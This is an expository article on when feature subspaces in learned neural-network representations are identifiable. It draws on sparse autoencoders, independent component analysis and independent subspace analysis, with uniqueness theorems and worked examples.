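# Identifiability of feature subspaces in learned representations, and what it means for interpretability

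## What does it mean for a feature subspace to be identifiable?

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data of the right kind would determine its value. If two different values would produce exactly the same data, the quantity is unidentifiable, because no amount of data could distinguish them. This matters for interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks. Researchers routinely split a network's internal numbers into parts and give each part a meaning, such as gender for one direction or the days of the week for a certain plane. Sometimes a different split would have fitted the same numbers equally well, and then the label describes a choice that the researcher or the software made.

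### Activations, features and subspaces

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a vector of numbers, the activation x. It has d coordinates, and in a large language model d runs into the thousands. A feature is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent in its activations. The most common hypothesis gives each feature a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation as a weighted sum,

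x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …,

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and the number aᵢ measures how strongly the feature is present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, illustrate this with the word "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

We can't read these directions off the coordinates of x. In many layers, we could multiply the activation by any invertible matrix M and the next layer's weights by M⁻¹, and the network would compute the same function with different axes. The exception is layers that apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which singles out the axes. Elhage and colleagues remark that features still seem identifiable in an informal sense. For example, "cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" look like mixtures. But both pairs span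 the same plane and carry the same information, so we need a reason beyond the geometry of the plane to prefer one pair.

Some features need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, which requires a plane. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into lower-dimensional parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. A feature subspace is a linear subspace of activation space, often of several dimensions, that researchers take to carry one feature or one group of dependent features. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define a feature only as a subspace and treat its meaning as a separate empirical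 question.

Networks also seem able to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. In a small experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were often active, but when each was rarely active, it arranged all five as a pentagon and tolerated some interference between them. High-dimensional spaces can fit many features with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension d, even though only d directions can be exactly perpendicular. Superposition makes the features harder to recover, because there are more unknown directions than coordinates and inverting a matrix cannot separate them. Recovering them requires an extra assumption, usually that only a few features are active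 at once.

### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) builds that assumption into a small network trained on the activations of a large one. An encoder turns x into a longer vector z, the code, and a decoder rebuilds x from it:

z = σ(E(x − b) + c),  x̂ = Dz + b.

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Training minimises the loss

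‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (a penalty on active entries of z),

although a popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and simply keeps the k largest entries. The columns of D are the atoms, and together they form the dictionary. In their main experiment on GPT-2, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used 16,384 atoms, of which 64 were active at a time.

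No SAE is strictly unique. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that reordering the rows of E and the columns of D in the same way gives the same function, with the same features in a different order. With some choices of σ, one can also double an entry of the code and halve its atom, which is why standard training fixes every atom at length one. These differences are harmless, but larger ones are a concern, and a low loss does not rule them out. Joshi and colleagues note that an SAE that reconstructs well describes a basis but does not yet establish that the basis is unique.

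In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, however, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that uniqueness is possible under some conditions. If activations are sparse sums of well-separated atoms, and the active atoms occur in rich enough combinations, then any other well-separated dictionary of the same size and sparsity is the same dictionary reordered. Whether real activations meet those conditions has to be tested empirically.

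### Unique up to what?

Under the strict textbook definition, a statistical model with parameter θ is identifiable if P(x; θ₁) = P(x; θ₂) for every x implies θ₁ = θ₂. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the example of a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is the same for (μ, σ) = (1, 2) and (10, 20), and the pair is not identifiable. Since the ratio is identifiable, it is more useful to call the pair identifiable up to multiplication by a common positive number.

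A representation is likewise identifiable up to a class of transformations if any two solutions that fit equally well differ only by a transformation in that class. A smaller class gives a stronger result. A claim about the representation is safe only if it stays true under every transformation in the class. Four classes recur in the literature.

| Class | How two equally good solutions may differ | What they have in common |
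|---|---|---|
| Signed permutation | Order and sign of the coordinates | Every individual axis |
| Rotation (reflections included) | Any turn of the whole set of axes | Distances and angles between inputs' representations |
| Invertible linear map | Any turn, stretch or shear | Which properties a linear readout can extract |
| Block-wise invertible map | Any invertible change of coordinates within a group; groups of equal size may trade places | The subspace of each group, but no direction inside it |

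The last row is the one that concerns feature subspaces. Suppose the activation is a sum over groups of sources,

x = A₁s₁ + A₂s₂ + …,

where each sᵢ is now a short vector and the columns of Aᵢ span the subspace of group i. Pick any invertible matrix B, replace s₁ by Bs₁ and A₁ by A₁B⁻¹, and x stays exactly as it was. The columns of A₁B⁻¹ also span exactly the same subspace as those of A₁. So to call the feature subspaces identifiable is to say that any two equally good solutions differ by no more than a block-wise invertible map. How much this tells anyone depends on the size of the groups. If every group has one member, it fixes each direction, leaving only order and scale open. If a single group fills the whole space, it says nothing.

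### Why data alone may not pick the axes

Two Gaussian sources are enough to show the basic failure. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent, each with mean zero and variance one. Their joint density is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now turn the axes by any angle θ:

t₁ = s₁ cos θ − s₂ sin θ,  t₂ = s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ.

Each new variable has variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. Their covariance is cos θ sin θ − sin θ cos θ = 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance implies independence. So t₁ and t₂ are again independent standard Gaussians. Even a billion samples would form a round cloud with no preferred axes. Hyvärinen and colleagues make the same point for n sources and an orthogonal mixing matrix U: the density of x = Us does not depend on U. Psychologists and statisticians who used factor analysis, an older method for finding hidden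 variables, knew this as the problem of factor rotation.

This ambiguity arises because s₁ and s₂ are Gaussian. If they were instead spread evenly over a square, rotating them by 45 degrees would turn the square into a diamond. When t₁ was near either end of its range, t₂ would have to be near zero. The rotated variables would therefore depend on each other, and the researcher could tell that the axes were wrong. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this kind of evidence to recover one-dimensional sources that it assumes are statistically independent.

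Even when the sources are Gaussian, the subspace they occupy can be identified. Suppose the two sources enter a thousand-dimensional activation space through x = Vs, where V has two independent columns. Every activation then lies on one plane through the origin. A handful of samples determines that plane, but the axes within it stay undetermined no matter how many samples we collect. Gerasimov and colleagues report something similar for SAEs, whose unstable atoms don't recur individually from run to run, although the subspaces they span do.

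### Repeatable and correct

Two different demands hide behind the word "identifiable", and Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, give each its own definition. Let f be the function that turns an input into its representation in a model trained to the minimum of its expected loss, and let f′ be the same function from another training run that also reached the minimum. The representation is statistically identifiable up to a class H, with tolerance ε, if for any two such runs there is a transformation h in H with

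‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε.

This means that some permitted transformation of the second run's representation brings it within ε of the first run's for every input, except a set of inputs with probability zero. Setting ε to zero gives exact identifiability. The value of ε means little unless the scale of the representations is also given, since any two bounded representations meet the condition if ε is large enough.

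For structural identifiability, suppose that hidden variables generated the data, and let u(x) be their values for input x. The representation identifies u up to H, with tolerance ε, if every run that reaches the minimum has some h in H with

‖h∘f − u‖ ≤ ε.

Statistical identifiability means that runs match each other. Structural identifiability is the stronger condition that each run matches the truth, which implies that the runs also match each other. If two runs each lie within δ of the truth u, they lie within 2Cδ of each other, where C bounds how much transformations in H can stretch distances.

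The converse is false, because a method can return the same answer every time and still be wrong. Nelson and colleagues illustrate this with misspecified regression. Suppose the true relation is y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an analyst fits a straight line. With enough data, every fit returns the line y = x − 1/6. The slope and intercept are repeatable, but the line is only the closest approximation to the true relation that the method can express.

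SAEs can go wrong in the same way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE that could use only 5 at a time. It reached a mean squared error of 2.73 by blending features that tended to occur together. An SAE with the correct dictionary and the same limit had an error of 4.88. They also prove that when the limit is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss, so training moves away from it whatever the initial weights. Agreement between reruns would not show that the SAE had found the correct features, because an incorrect dictionary has a lower loss.

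Both definitions assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which real training lacks. When reruns disagree, the loss may have several equally good minima, or the runs may have stopped at different local optima. Paulo and Belrose give the second explanation for the disagreement they measured between SAEs.

### Three comparisons

Papers on whether features are "real" or artifacts of the method tend to make one of three comparisons, and researchers often cite evidence from one comparison to support another.

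The simplest test is to rerun the method on a single network. Paulo and Belrose kept the network, the data and the data order fixed and changed only the seed, which sets an SAE's random initial weights. They then paired the atoms of the two SAEs to maximize their average similarity, since the order of atoms carries no meaning. In this setting, an artifact is a feature that exists only because of the seed. Because the test needs no knowledge of the true features, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) adopt it as their definition of an identifiable SAE in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They require both dictionaries and codes to match approximately, up to a signed permutation (reordering the atoms and flipping their signs). Codes must be compared too because, as they prove, for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct equally well but activate different atoms on the same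 input. This standard is strict for claims about subspaces, since the atoms of two SAEs can span the same plane along different axes and still fail the test.

A second comparison applies the method to two separately trained networks, say with the same design and data but different seeds. Their activation spaces share no coordinates, so the angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other is meaningless without an estimated map between the spaces. A match after a rotation is stronger evidence than a match after an arbitrary linear map, so the choice of map is part of the result. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues measure alignment between such pairs under several classes of map, and prove that under certain conditions the networks' representations must nearly agree. A feature that the method recovers in every rerun on one network can still be missing from the other. It would then be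 a property of that one network, rather than an artifact of the SAE or something the training task forces on every network. Before attributing a mismatch to the networks, one has to know how much the method's results vary across reruns on a single network.

Agreement between SAEs can also mislead, because it may partly be an artifact of a shared random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped another team find matching features in neighbouring layers.

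The remaining comparison is with the variables that generated the data, and it is the only direct test of structural identifiability. An artifact here is a distortion that the method's own assumptions produce, and it may appear in every run. Researchers can usually make this comparison only on synthetic data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on sparse sums of 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Three of them explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. The scoring rule matters as much here as it does for reruns. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic activations, pairs atoms with true directions and averages the absolute cosine between them, so its score ignores only order and sign. An SAE that found the right plane but rotated its two perpendicular axes by 45 degrees would score about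 0.71 on that plane instead of 1.

For a real language model, it is not obvious what the true features would be. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) describe hidden variables that generate the data and a network that turns the data into activations, but they concede that positing such variables is controversial. Even if these variables exist, they may differ from the quantities the network computes with. A network may not use a variable that shaped its training data, or it may use a quantity that nobody would list among the causes of the text.

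## When does independence between groups make the subspaces unique?

Independence alone can't determine the axes of Gaussian sources, as the rotated pair above showed. For non-Gaussian sources it usually can, and the same holds for groups of sources when no group can be split into smaller independent groups. The result for groups has the same form as the result for single sources, which is older and easier to follow.

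### One-dimensional sources

Linear ICA assumes that the observed vector is

x = As,

where the entries of s are statistically independent and A, the mixing matrix, is unknown. Some freedom is built into this model. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, writes it out: we can reorder the sources along with the columns of A, rescale a source and shrink its column to match, or move a constant from a source into an overall offset. Uniqueness means that no other freedom remains.

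The standard result goes back to Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*. It is easiest to state after whitening, a linear transformation that makes all coordinates uncorrelated with variance one. If s and s′ are two whitened candidates for the sources of the same data, then s′ = Cs for some orthogonal matrix C (a rotation or reflection). Suppose the entries of s are independent, none is constant, and at most one is Gaussian. Then, as *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) restates Comon's theorem, three conditions are equivalent: the entries of s′ are pairwise independent, they are mutually independent, and C only reorders the sources and flips signs.

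Comon's proof uses a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich found in the 1950s. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian. So a non-Gaussian source can contribute to only one entry of s′, and its column of C contains a single ±1. If one source is Gaussian, its column must be perpendicular to all the others, so it can have a nonzero entry in only one position. If two sources were Gaussian, their columns could rotate in a plane, which is why the theorem allows at most one Gaussian source.

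Later work relaxed the assumption of full independence. In *Beyond independent component analysis*, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) prove that pairwise mean independence, where knowing one source doesn't change the expected value of another, is enough for identifiability. They also prove that no weaker form of independence is enough.

None of this helps if some sources are strongly dependent. In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, Theis mixed a one-dimensional source with a two-dimensional source whose coordinates no linear map could make independent, then ran three standard ICA algorithms 100 times each. None of the runs recovered the original mixing matrix. An ICA algorithm still returns axes in this situation, but they depend on the algorithm and its measure of independence. Two of the three algorithms did separate the two-dimensional source from the one-dimensional one,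 so their output was still useful for finding the subspaces.

### From directions to subspaces

In *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, Cardoso (1998) removed the scale ambiguity from ICA by using one-dimensional subspaces as the model's parameters. He showed that the model is then uniquely identified, because rescaling a vector doesn't change the line it spans. The subspaces don't have to be lines, so he extended the model to components of any dimension.

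The model is then the sum over groups from the previous section, x = A₁s₁ + A₂s₂ + …, with the groups independent of one another and the entries within a group free to depend on each other. Let Wᵢ be the rows of A⁻¹ that extract sᵢ from x. The part of the activation that belongs to group i is then

xᵢ = Aᵢsᵢ = AᵢWᵢx.

A change of coordinates B inside the group turns Aᵢ into AᵢB⁻¹ and Wᵢ into BWᵢ but leaves the product AᵢWᵢ unchanged. So the group's contribution to each activation is well defined, even though the coordinates inside the group are not. For this reason, *Second-Order Multidimensional Independent Component Analysis*, Lahat's 2012 thesis, uses the projections AᵢWᵢ throughout its analysis.

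AᵢWᵢ projects onto subspace i by removing whatever lies in the other subspaces. It therefore depends on all of them, and is generally not the perpendicular projection. A researcher who knows only subspace i can't yet say how much of a given activation belongs to it.

Cardoso's example was the electrocardiogram. Lahat explains that the signal from a single heart can need several dimensions because the heart electrically resembles a dipole rotating in space, so electrodes at different places record different combinations of the dipole's coordinates. Splitting that signal into one-dimensional sources would produce numbers with no separate physical meaning.

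### Irreducible blocks

Cardoso gave no uniqueness theorem for his general model. Theis proved one for groups that all have the same known size k, but the groups in real datasets rarely have sizes that are known and equal. If the sizes are left open, requiring the groups to be independent isn't enough to make the split unique. For example, if three groups are independent, merging two of them gives another valid split, and so does merging all three.

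In 2006, Theis solved this by requiring every group to be as small as possible. He calls Y an independent component of a random vector X if some invertible linear map turns X into a pair (Y, Z) with Y and Z independent. A vector is irreducible if it has no independent component of lower dimension. An independent subspace analysis (ISA) of X is an invertible linear map that turns X into independent, irreducible blocks.

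The blocks must be jointly independent. Pairwise independence was enough for single non-Gaussian sources in Comon's setting, but Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz point out in *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution* that it isn't enough under the ISA model. For example, if two fair coins take values ±1 and a third variable is their product, any two of the three variables are independent, yet any two determine the third. The three form one irreducible block of dimension three.

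ISA's notion of irreducibility differs from the one Engels and colleagues used for the circle of weekdays, because they also count a feature as reducible if its parts are never active together. For example, two features of strength one might each be present sometimes, but never together. Their values are then (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and no change of basis makes the coordinates independent. ISA therefore keeps them in one plane, although Engels and colleagues would treat them as two features.

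Theis's theorem is that every random vector with finite covariance has an ISA, and that any two ISAs of it differ only in these ways:

- blocks of the same dimension may trade places;
- each block may undergo an invertible linear map;
- all the Gaussian sources together form one part, within which any invertible linear map is allowed.

We can always find a decomposition into independent blocks that don't split further, simply by splitting until we can't continue. Proving that this decomposition is unique is harder. Uniqueness also determines the number of blocks and their dimensions, so an analyst with unlimited data wouldn't have to choose whether to describe a feature by a line, a plane or a three-dimensional space.

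The mixing must be linear and invertible, which rules out superposition, where there are more sources than dimensions. If there are fewer sources than dimensions, the activations occupy only part of the space. We can find the empty directions from the covariance matrix and drop them, which makes the mixing invertible.

Unlike ICA, the theorem covers any vector with finite covariance, whether or not separate sources generated it. But the decomposition may be uninformative, with a single block that fills the whole space. The blocks also depend on the distribution of activations, and therefore on the inputs. Two features that are independent across encyclopedia articles might be dependent across computer code, and an ISA on the code would then merge them. If the activations come from independent, irreducible, non-Gaussian groups through an invertible linear map, the blocks are those groups,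 so the theorem gives structural identifiability.

### The Gaussian part

Although the axes of Gaussian sources stay undetermined, we can still separate these sources from everything else if we choose the smallest non-Gaussian subspace that leaves an independent Gaussian remainder. Suppose x contains a coin flip z and two Gaussian variables g₁ and g₂, all independent. An analyst who asks for a two-dimensional non-Gaussian subspace could get the span of z and g₁, of z and g₂, or of z and any linear combination of g₁ and g₂, because each choice leaves an independent Gaussian remainder. An analyst who asks for a one-dimensional subspace can get only the span of z.

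*Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction* (Theis, Kawanabe and Müller, 2011) proves the general version, that the split into a non-Gaussian and a Gaussian subspace is unique exactly when the non-Gaussian subspace has the smallest possible dimension (leaving aside the trivial split in which it is the whole space). This means the Gaussian subspace must include every Gaussian variable that is independent of the rest.

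A variable that is Gaussian by itself may still belong to the non-Gaussian part. Suppose g is a Gaussian variable with mean zero and z is an independent fair coin flip with values ±1. Then g and zg are both Gaussian and uncorrelated, but they are dependent because they always have the same absolute value. Together they form a non-Gaussian block of dimension two. A method that discarded every variable that looked Gaussian by itself would lose this block.

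### Why there is no second split

The argument for uniqueness uses the characteristic function of a random vector,

φ(t) = E[exp(i tᵀs)],

which determines the distribution completely. For independent blocks it is a product with one factor per block, so its logarithm is a sum of functions ψₚ, one for each block p. Every second derivative of that sum that involves two different blocks is therefore zero. *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* used this property to give a simpler proof of Comon's result, and it works for blocks too.

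Let s and s′ be two irreducible splits of the same whitened data. Then s′ = Ms with M orthogonal. Write Mⱼₚ for the part of M that carries old block p into new block j, and Hₚ for the matrix of second derivatives of ψₚ. New blocks j and k can be independent only if

Σₚ Mⱼₚ Hₚ(uₚ) Mₖₚᵀ = 0

for all values of the uₚ. These can vary separately, so no single term may change when its own uₚ does. With Dₚ(u) = Hₚ(u) − Hₚ(0), this gives

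Mⱼₚ Dₚ(u) Mₖₚᵀ = 0 for every u.

When all blocks are one-dimensional, this is a product of three numbers. Either source p is absent from one of the two outputs, or Dₚ is zero everywhere. If Dₚ is zero everywhere, ψₚ is quadratic and the source is Gaussian, which is the exception in Comon's theorem.

For larger blocks, define Bⱼ = MⱼₚᵀMⱼₚ, which records how much of each direction in block p ends up in new block j. Since M is orthogonal, the Bⱼ add up to the identity matrix I. Multiplying the condition by Mⱼₚᵀ on the left and Mₖₚ on the right, and summing over all k other than j, gives

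Bⱼ Dₚ(u) (I − Bⱼ) = 0.

Since Bⱼ and Dₚ(u) are both symmetric, the equation above implies that they commute. Suppose Bⱼ had two different eigenvalues, meaning that new block j received more of some directions in block p than of others. The eigenspaces of Bⱼ would then split ψₚ into a sum of two functions of separate variables, and block p would consist of two independent parts. But block p is irreducible, so Bⱼ must be a multiple cI of the identity. The equation becomes c(1 − c)Dₚ(u) = 0, and since a non-Gaussian block has a nonzero Dₚ, c is either 0 or 1. Block p therefore lies entirely within one new block. By the same argument in the other direction, that new block lies within one old block, so the two coincide.

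Finite covariance guarantees that the second derivatives exist. The derivation also takes the logarithm of φ everywhere, which is possible only if φ is never zero, so the general proof has to work around the zeros. Theis and colleagues do this in their proof for the Gaussian split by taking logarithms only locally. Theis's 2006 sketch of the full theorem reduces it to the lemma that any irreducible component of s equals one of the original blocks up to an invertible map. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007) again sketches a proof with no restriction on group sizes, and extends the analysis to extracting subspaces.

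### A ring and a coin

Consider a three-dimensional example. One source is a point on a ring,

r = (√2 cos θ, √2 sin θ),

with the angle θ uniform, much like an idealised version of the weekday circle. The other is a fair coin z with values ±1, independent of θ. All three coordinates r₁, r₂ and z have mean zero and variance one, and no two of them are correlated.

The ring is irreducible. If two coordinates are independent, every possible value of one can occur with every possible value of the other. An invertible linear map turns a circle into an ellipse, and on an ellipse, the possible values of one coordinate depend on the value of the other.

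Now suppose an analyst gets the split wrong by turning the axes r₁ and z through 45 degrees:

y₁ = (r₁ + z)/√2,  y₂ = (r₁ − z)/√2.

The analyst puts y₁ in one group, and y₂ and r₂ in the other. The covariance of y₁ and y₂ is (E[r₁²] − E[z²])/2 = 0, so any method that looks only at correlations, such as principal component analysis, would accept this split. Fourth-order statistics give it away. Since z² = 1,

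y₁²y₂² = (r₁² − 1)²/4.

The fourth moment of r₁ is 4E[cos⁴θ] = 1.5, which gives

E[y₁²y₂²] = (1.5 − 2 + 1)/4 = 0.125.

If y₁ and y₂ were independent, this would equal E[y₁²]E[y₂²] = 1.

The gap shrinks with the size of the error. For a turn through any angle α, the same calculation gives

E[y₁²y₂²] = 1 − 0.875 sin²(2α).

At 5 degrees the value is about 0.974, and an analyst would need roughly 3,000 independent samples for the difference from 1 to reach two standard errors. A modest dataset may therefore leave the orientation of even an identifiable subspace uncertain by several degrees.

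This test could miss the error if a different source replaced the coin. If z had a fourth moment of 4.5 instead of 1, E[y₁²y₂²] would be exactly 1 at every angle. But y₁ and y₂ would still be dependent, and at 45 degrees E[y₁³y₂] would be −0.75 instead of zero. Uniqueness means that every wrong split leaves some dependence between the groups, but an analyst has to choose a statistic that can detect it. Forré makes the related point that ICA's identifiability requires non-Gaussian sources, which is a weaker condition than requiring a fourth moment that differs from a Gaussian's.

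### Finding the blocks by joint block diagonalization

Theis's algorithm looks for all the fourth-order evidence at once. After whitening the data, it computes a set of n × n matrices from the fourth moments, one for each pair of coordinates i and j:

Cᵢⱼ = E[xᵢxⱼ xxᵀ] − Eᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼᵀ − tr(Eᵢⱼ)I,

where Eᵢⱼ has a 1 in position (i, j) and zeros elsewhere, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The subtracted terms are what a Gaussian would have produced. In the coordinates of the true sources, every entry that links two independent groups is zero, so all the matrices are block-diagonal with the same blocks. The task is then to find one rotation that makes them block-diagonal together.

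For the ring and the coin, in the correct coordinates, C₁₁ is diagonal with entries −1.5, −0.5 and 0, and C₃₃ is diagonal with entries 0, 0 and −2. C₁₂ has −0.5 in positions (1, 2) and (2, 1) and zeros elsewhere. No rotation of the ring's plane makes both C₁₁ and C₁₂ diagonal, so the algorithm can't split the plane into two lines. In every matrix, the off-diagonal entries in the coin's row and column are zero.

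In practice, Theis first rotates the matrices to make them as nearly diagonal as possible, then reorders the coordinates to group the remaining off-diagonal entries into blocks. He proves that a correct block diagonalization, with suitably chosen axes inside each block, is a local minimum of the first step's cost function. Other local minima may exist, so the algorithm can stop at a wrong answer.

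To test it, he generated 100 random block-diagonal matrices of size 40 × 40, with blocks of dimension 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 6. He applied a random rotation and added noise with about a third of the signal's power. The algorithm wasn't given the block sizes, but it recovered all of them and the subspaces. He built the matrices directly instead of estimating them from samples, so this tested only the matrix step.

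A harder test used 10,000 samples of a ten-dimensional mixture with blocks of dimension 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. The algorithm split one of the two-dimensional blocks into two one-dimensional blocks, so it reported dimensions 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Joining those two recovered the original block, but Theis had to know which two to join. In a third test, on five-dimensional data with two Gaussian sources, recovery was nearly perfect in 99 of 100 runs.

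The error in the ten-dimensional test came from the threshold below which Theis treats matrix entries as zero. The theorem doesn't specify this threshold, but the algorithm needs one because estimated matrices are never exactly block-diagonal, and requiring exact zeros would always return one block containing everything. Theis used thresholds of 0.1, 0.015 and 0.01 in the three tests and found the ten-dimensional result quite sensitive to the choice. The dimensions of the blocks are therefore unique in theory, but in a finite dataset they depend partly on the threshold the analyst picks.

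Theis and colleagues set the threshold less arbitrarily for the split between Gaussian and non-Gaussian parts. They run the same procedure on purely Gaussian data of the same dimension and record how large the biggest eigenvalue gets by chance. Only eigenvalues above the 95th percentile of that distribution count as non-Gaussian structure. In tests on seven kinds of synthetic mixture, with 100 runs each, the estimated dimension was correct in 99 per cent of runs and off by one in the rest.

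### ICA first, grouping afterwards

An approach that needs less computation is to run ordinary ICA as if every source were one-dimensional, then group the resulting coordinates that depend on each other. Cardoso suspected from numerical experiments that this would work. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz proved that it does for certain sources in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*.

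Their version of ICA looks for the rotation that minimises the sum of the entropies H(yᵢ) of the output coordinates. Entropy here measures how spread out a continuous variable is, and at a fixed variance it is highest for a Gaussian. The theorem requires that each block u = (u₁, …, u_d) satisfy

H(w₁u₁ + … + w_d u_d) ≥ w₁²H(u₁) + … + w_d²H(u_d)

for every vector w of length one. In other words, no mixture of a block's coordinates may have lower entropy than the weighted average of the coordinates themselves. Mixtures across blocks obey this inequality automatically, because the blocks are independent. When we add up the inequalities for all the outputs, each source coordinate receives a total weight of one. No rotation can therefore have a lower total entropy than the true coordinates, and only the grouping remains to be found.

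The ring satisfies the condition with equality, since its projection has the same distribution in every direction. The theorem doesn't cover the coin, because a variable with two exact values has no finite entropy of this kind, but it would cover a coin whose values were spread slightly around +1 and −1. Szabó and colleagues also show that the theorem covers any two-dimensional source whose distribution stays the same when rotated by 90 degrees, as well as certain weakly dependent sources.

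These cases don't include every set of points spaced evenly around a circle. Twelve months represented as equally common, slightly blurred points with this spacing qualify, because a 90-degree turn moves each point three places on. Seven weekdays arranged in the same way don't qualify, because their lowest-entropy directions recur every 180/7 ≈ 25.7 degrees, and 90 degrees is three and a half such steps. The direction perpendicular to a lowest-entropy one generally has higher entropy, so the required inequality fails.

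The shortcut may still work on weekdays, because the condition is sufficient but not known to be necessary. In their paper on subspace deconvolution, Szabó and colleagues call it an open question which sources the shortcut works for. They didn't know whether their own test data met the condition, but the method worked on those data.

Grouping can go wrong even if the ICA step succeeds. Szabó and colleagues start from an arbitrary grouping and swap two coordinates between groups whenever the swap lowers the estimated dependence between groups. This often works, but they note that one can easily construct cases where it gets stuck and only a slower global search finds the correct grouping. A measure that compares variables two at a time would also miss the dependence among the two coins and their product, since every pair looks independent.

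Published results differ on how much accuracy the shortcut loses. Lahat proves that, when errors are small, separating one-dimensional sources and then clustering them has a larger mean square error than fitting the multidimensional model directly. Her proof concerns methods that use changes in covariance over time rather than non-Gaussianity. In experiments by Szabó and colleagues, however, general ISA solvers were no more efficient than ICA followed by grouping, and sometimes gave worse subspaces. The two findings are compatible because Lahat analyses each method's best solution, and a direct search over rotations may never reach its own. Szabó and colleagues report that such gradient-based searches can get stuck in poor local minima, and they chose the shortcut partly because ICA still works in high dimensions.

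## What stays undetermined inside a subspace?

ICA followed by grouping returns specific axes inside every block, but the uniqueness theorem covers only the blocks. An analyst who interprets those axes therefore needs some other reason to prefer them.

### Counting the free angles

For any invertible matrix B, replacing s₁ with Bs₁ and A₁ with A₁B⁻¹ changes the coordinates inside block 1 but leaves every activation unchanged. The result is another valid ISA solution. Bs₁ is independent of the other blocks because it depends only on s₁. It is also still irreducible, because if a linear map M split Bs₁ into independent parts, then MB would split s₁ too.

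Whitening narrows the choice. If s₁ and Bs₁ both have the identity matrix I as their covariance, then

I = cov(Bs₁) = B cov(s₁) Bᵀ = BBᵀ,

so B is a rotation or reflection. Szabó and Lőrincz (2006), in *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance*, give both versions of the ambiguity, before and after whitening.

In *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the ‘Curse of Dimensionality’*, Szabó and Lőrincz (2007) mixed ten two-dimensional sources into 20 dimensions. Each source was a random point on the image of a letter from A to J. With 20,000 samples, their error score averaged 0.75 per cent. The score is zero whenever each recovered block draws on exactly one true block, so a recovered letter could be rotated or mirrored and still count as perfect. Without whitening, it could also be stretched or slanted and still score zero.

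In n dimensions, a rotation has n(n − 1)/2 free parameters, one angle for each pair of axes. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 coordinates, which gives 768 × 767/2 = 294,528 angles after whitening. Suppose ISA found twelve blocks of 64 dimensions. Each would have 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 internal angles, leaving 24,192 free in total. The other 270,336 angles each pair an axis in one block with an axis in another, and independence fixes them.

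Independence would therefore determine about 92 per cent of the angles, but none of the 2,016 within each block. Smaller blocks leave fewer angles undetermined. Splitting the space into 384 planes would leave only 384, while two blocks of 384 dimensions would leave 147,072, about half of the total.

### Can the data fix the axes when independence doesn't?

For the uniform ring, no rule could recover axes from the activations, because the ring has the same distribution after any rotation. The same is true of a Gaussian block, and of the data Hyvärinen and Köster used to test their ISA algorithm in *FastISA* (2006). They took 50,000 samples from a 40-dimensional Gaussian, split the coordinates into ten blocks of four, and multiplied the four coordinates of each block by a shared random number. The shared factor makes the coordinates dependent, but each block's distribution is still unchanged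 by rotation within the block. Their convergence proof is consistent with this, since it shows that errors mixing a block with other blocks shrink quadratically but errors inside the block need not shrink.

More seriously, two runs can disagree because the algorithm gets stuck in a local minimum. From random starting points, it always ended in one that mixed the blocks. Even when it started near the correct solution, it reached the global minimum in only 6 of 15 trials.

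Suppose a plane contains seven tight clusters, one for each day of the week, with unequal sizes and uneven spacing. We can't use independence to choose axes here either, because independent coordinates would arrange the clusters in a full grid. Seven is prime, so a grid of seven clusters must be a single line, and these clusters don't lie on a line.

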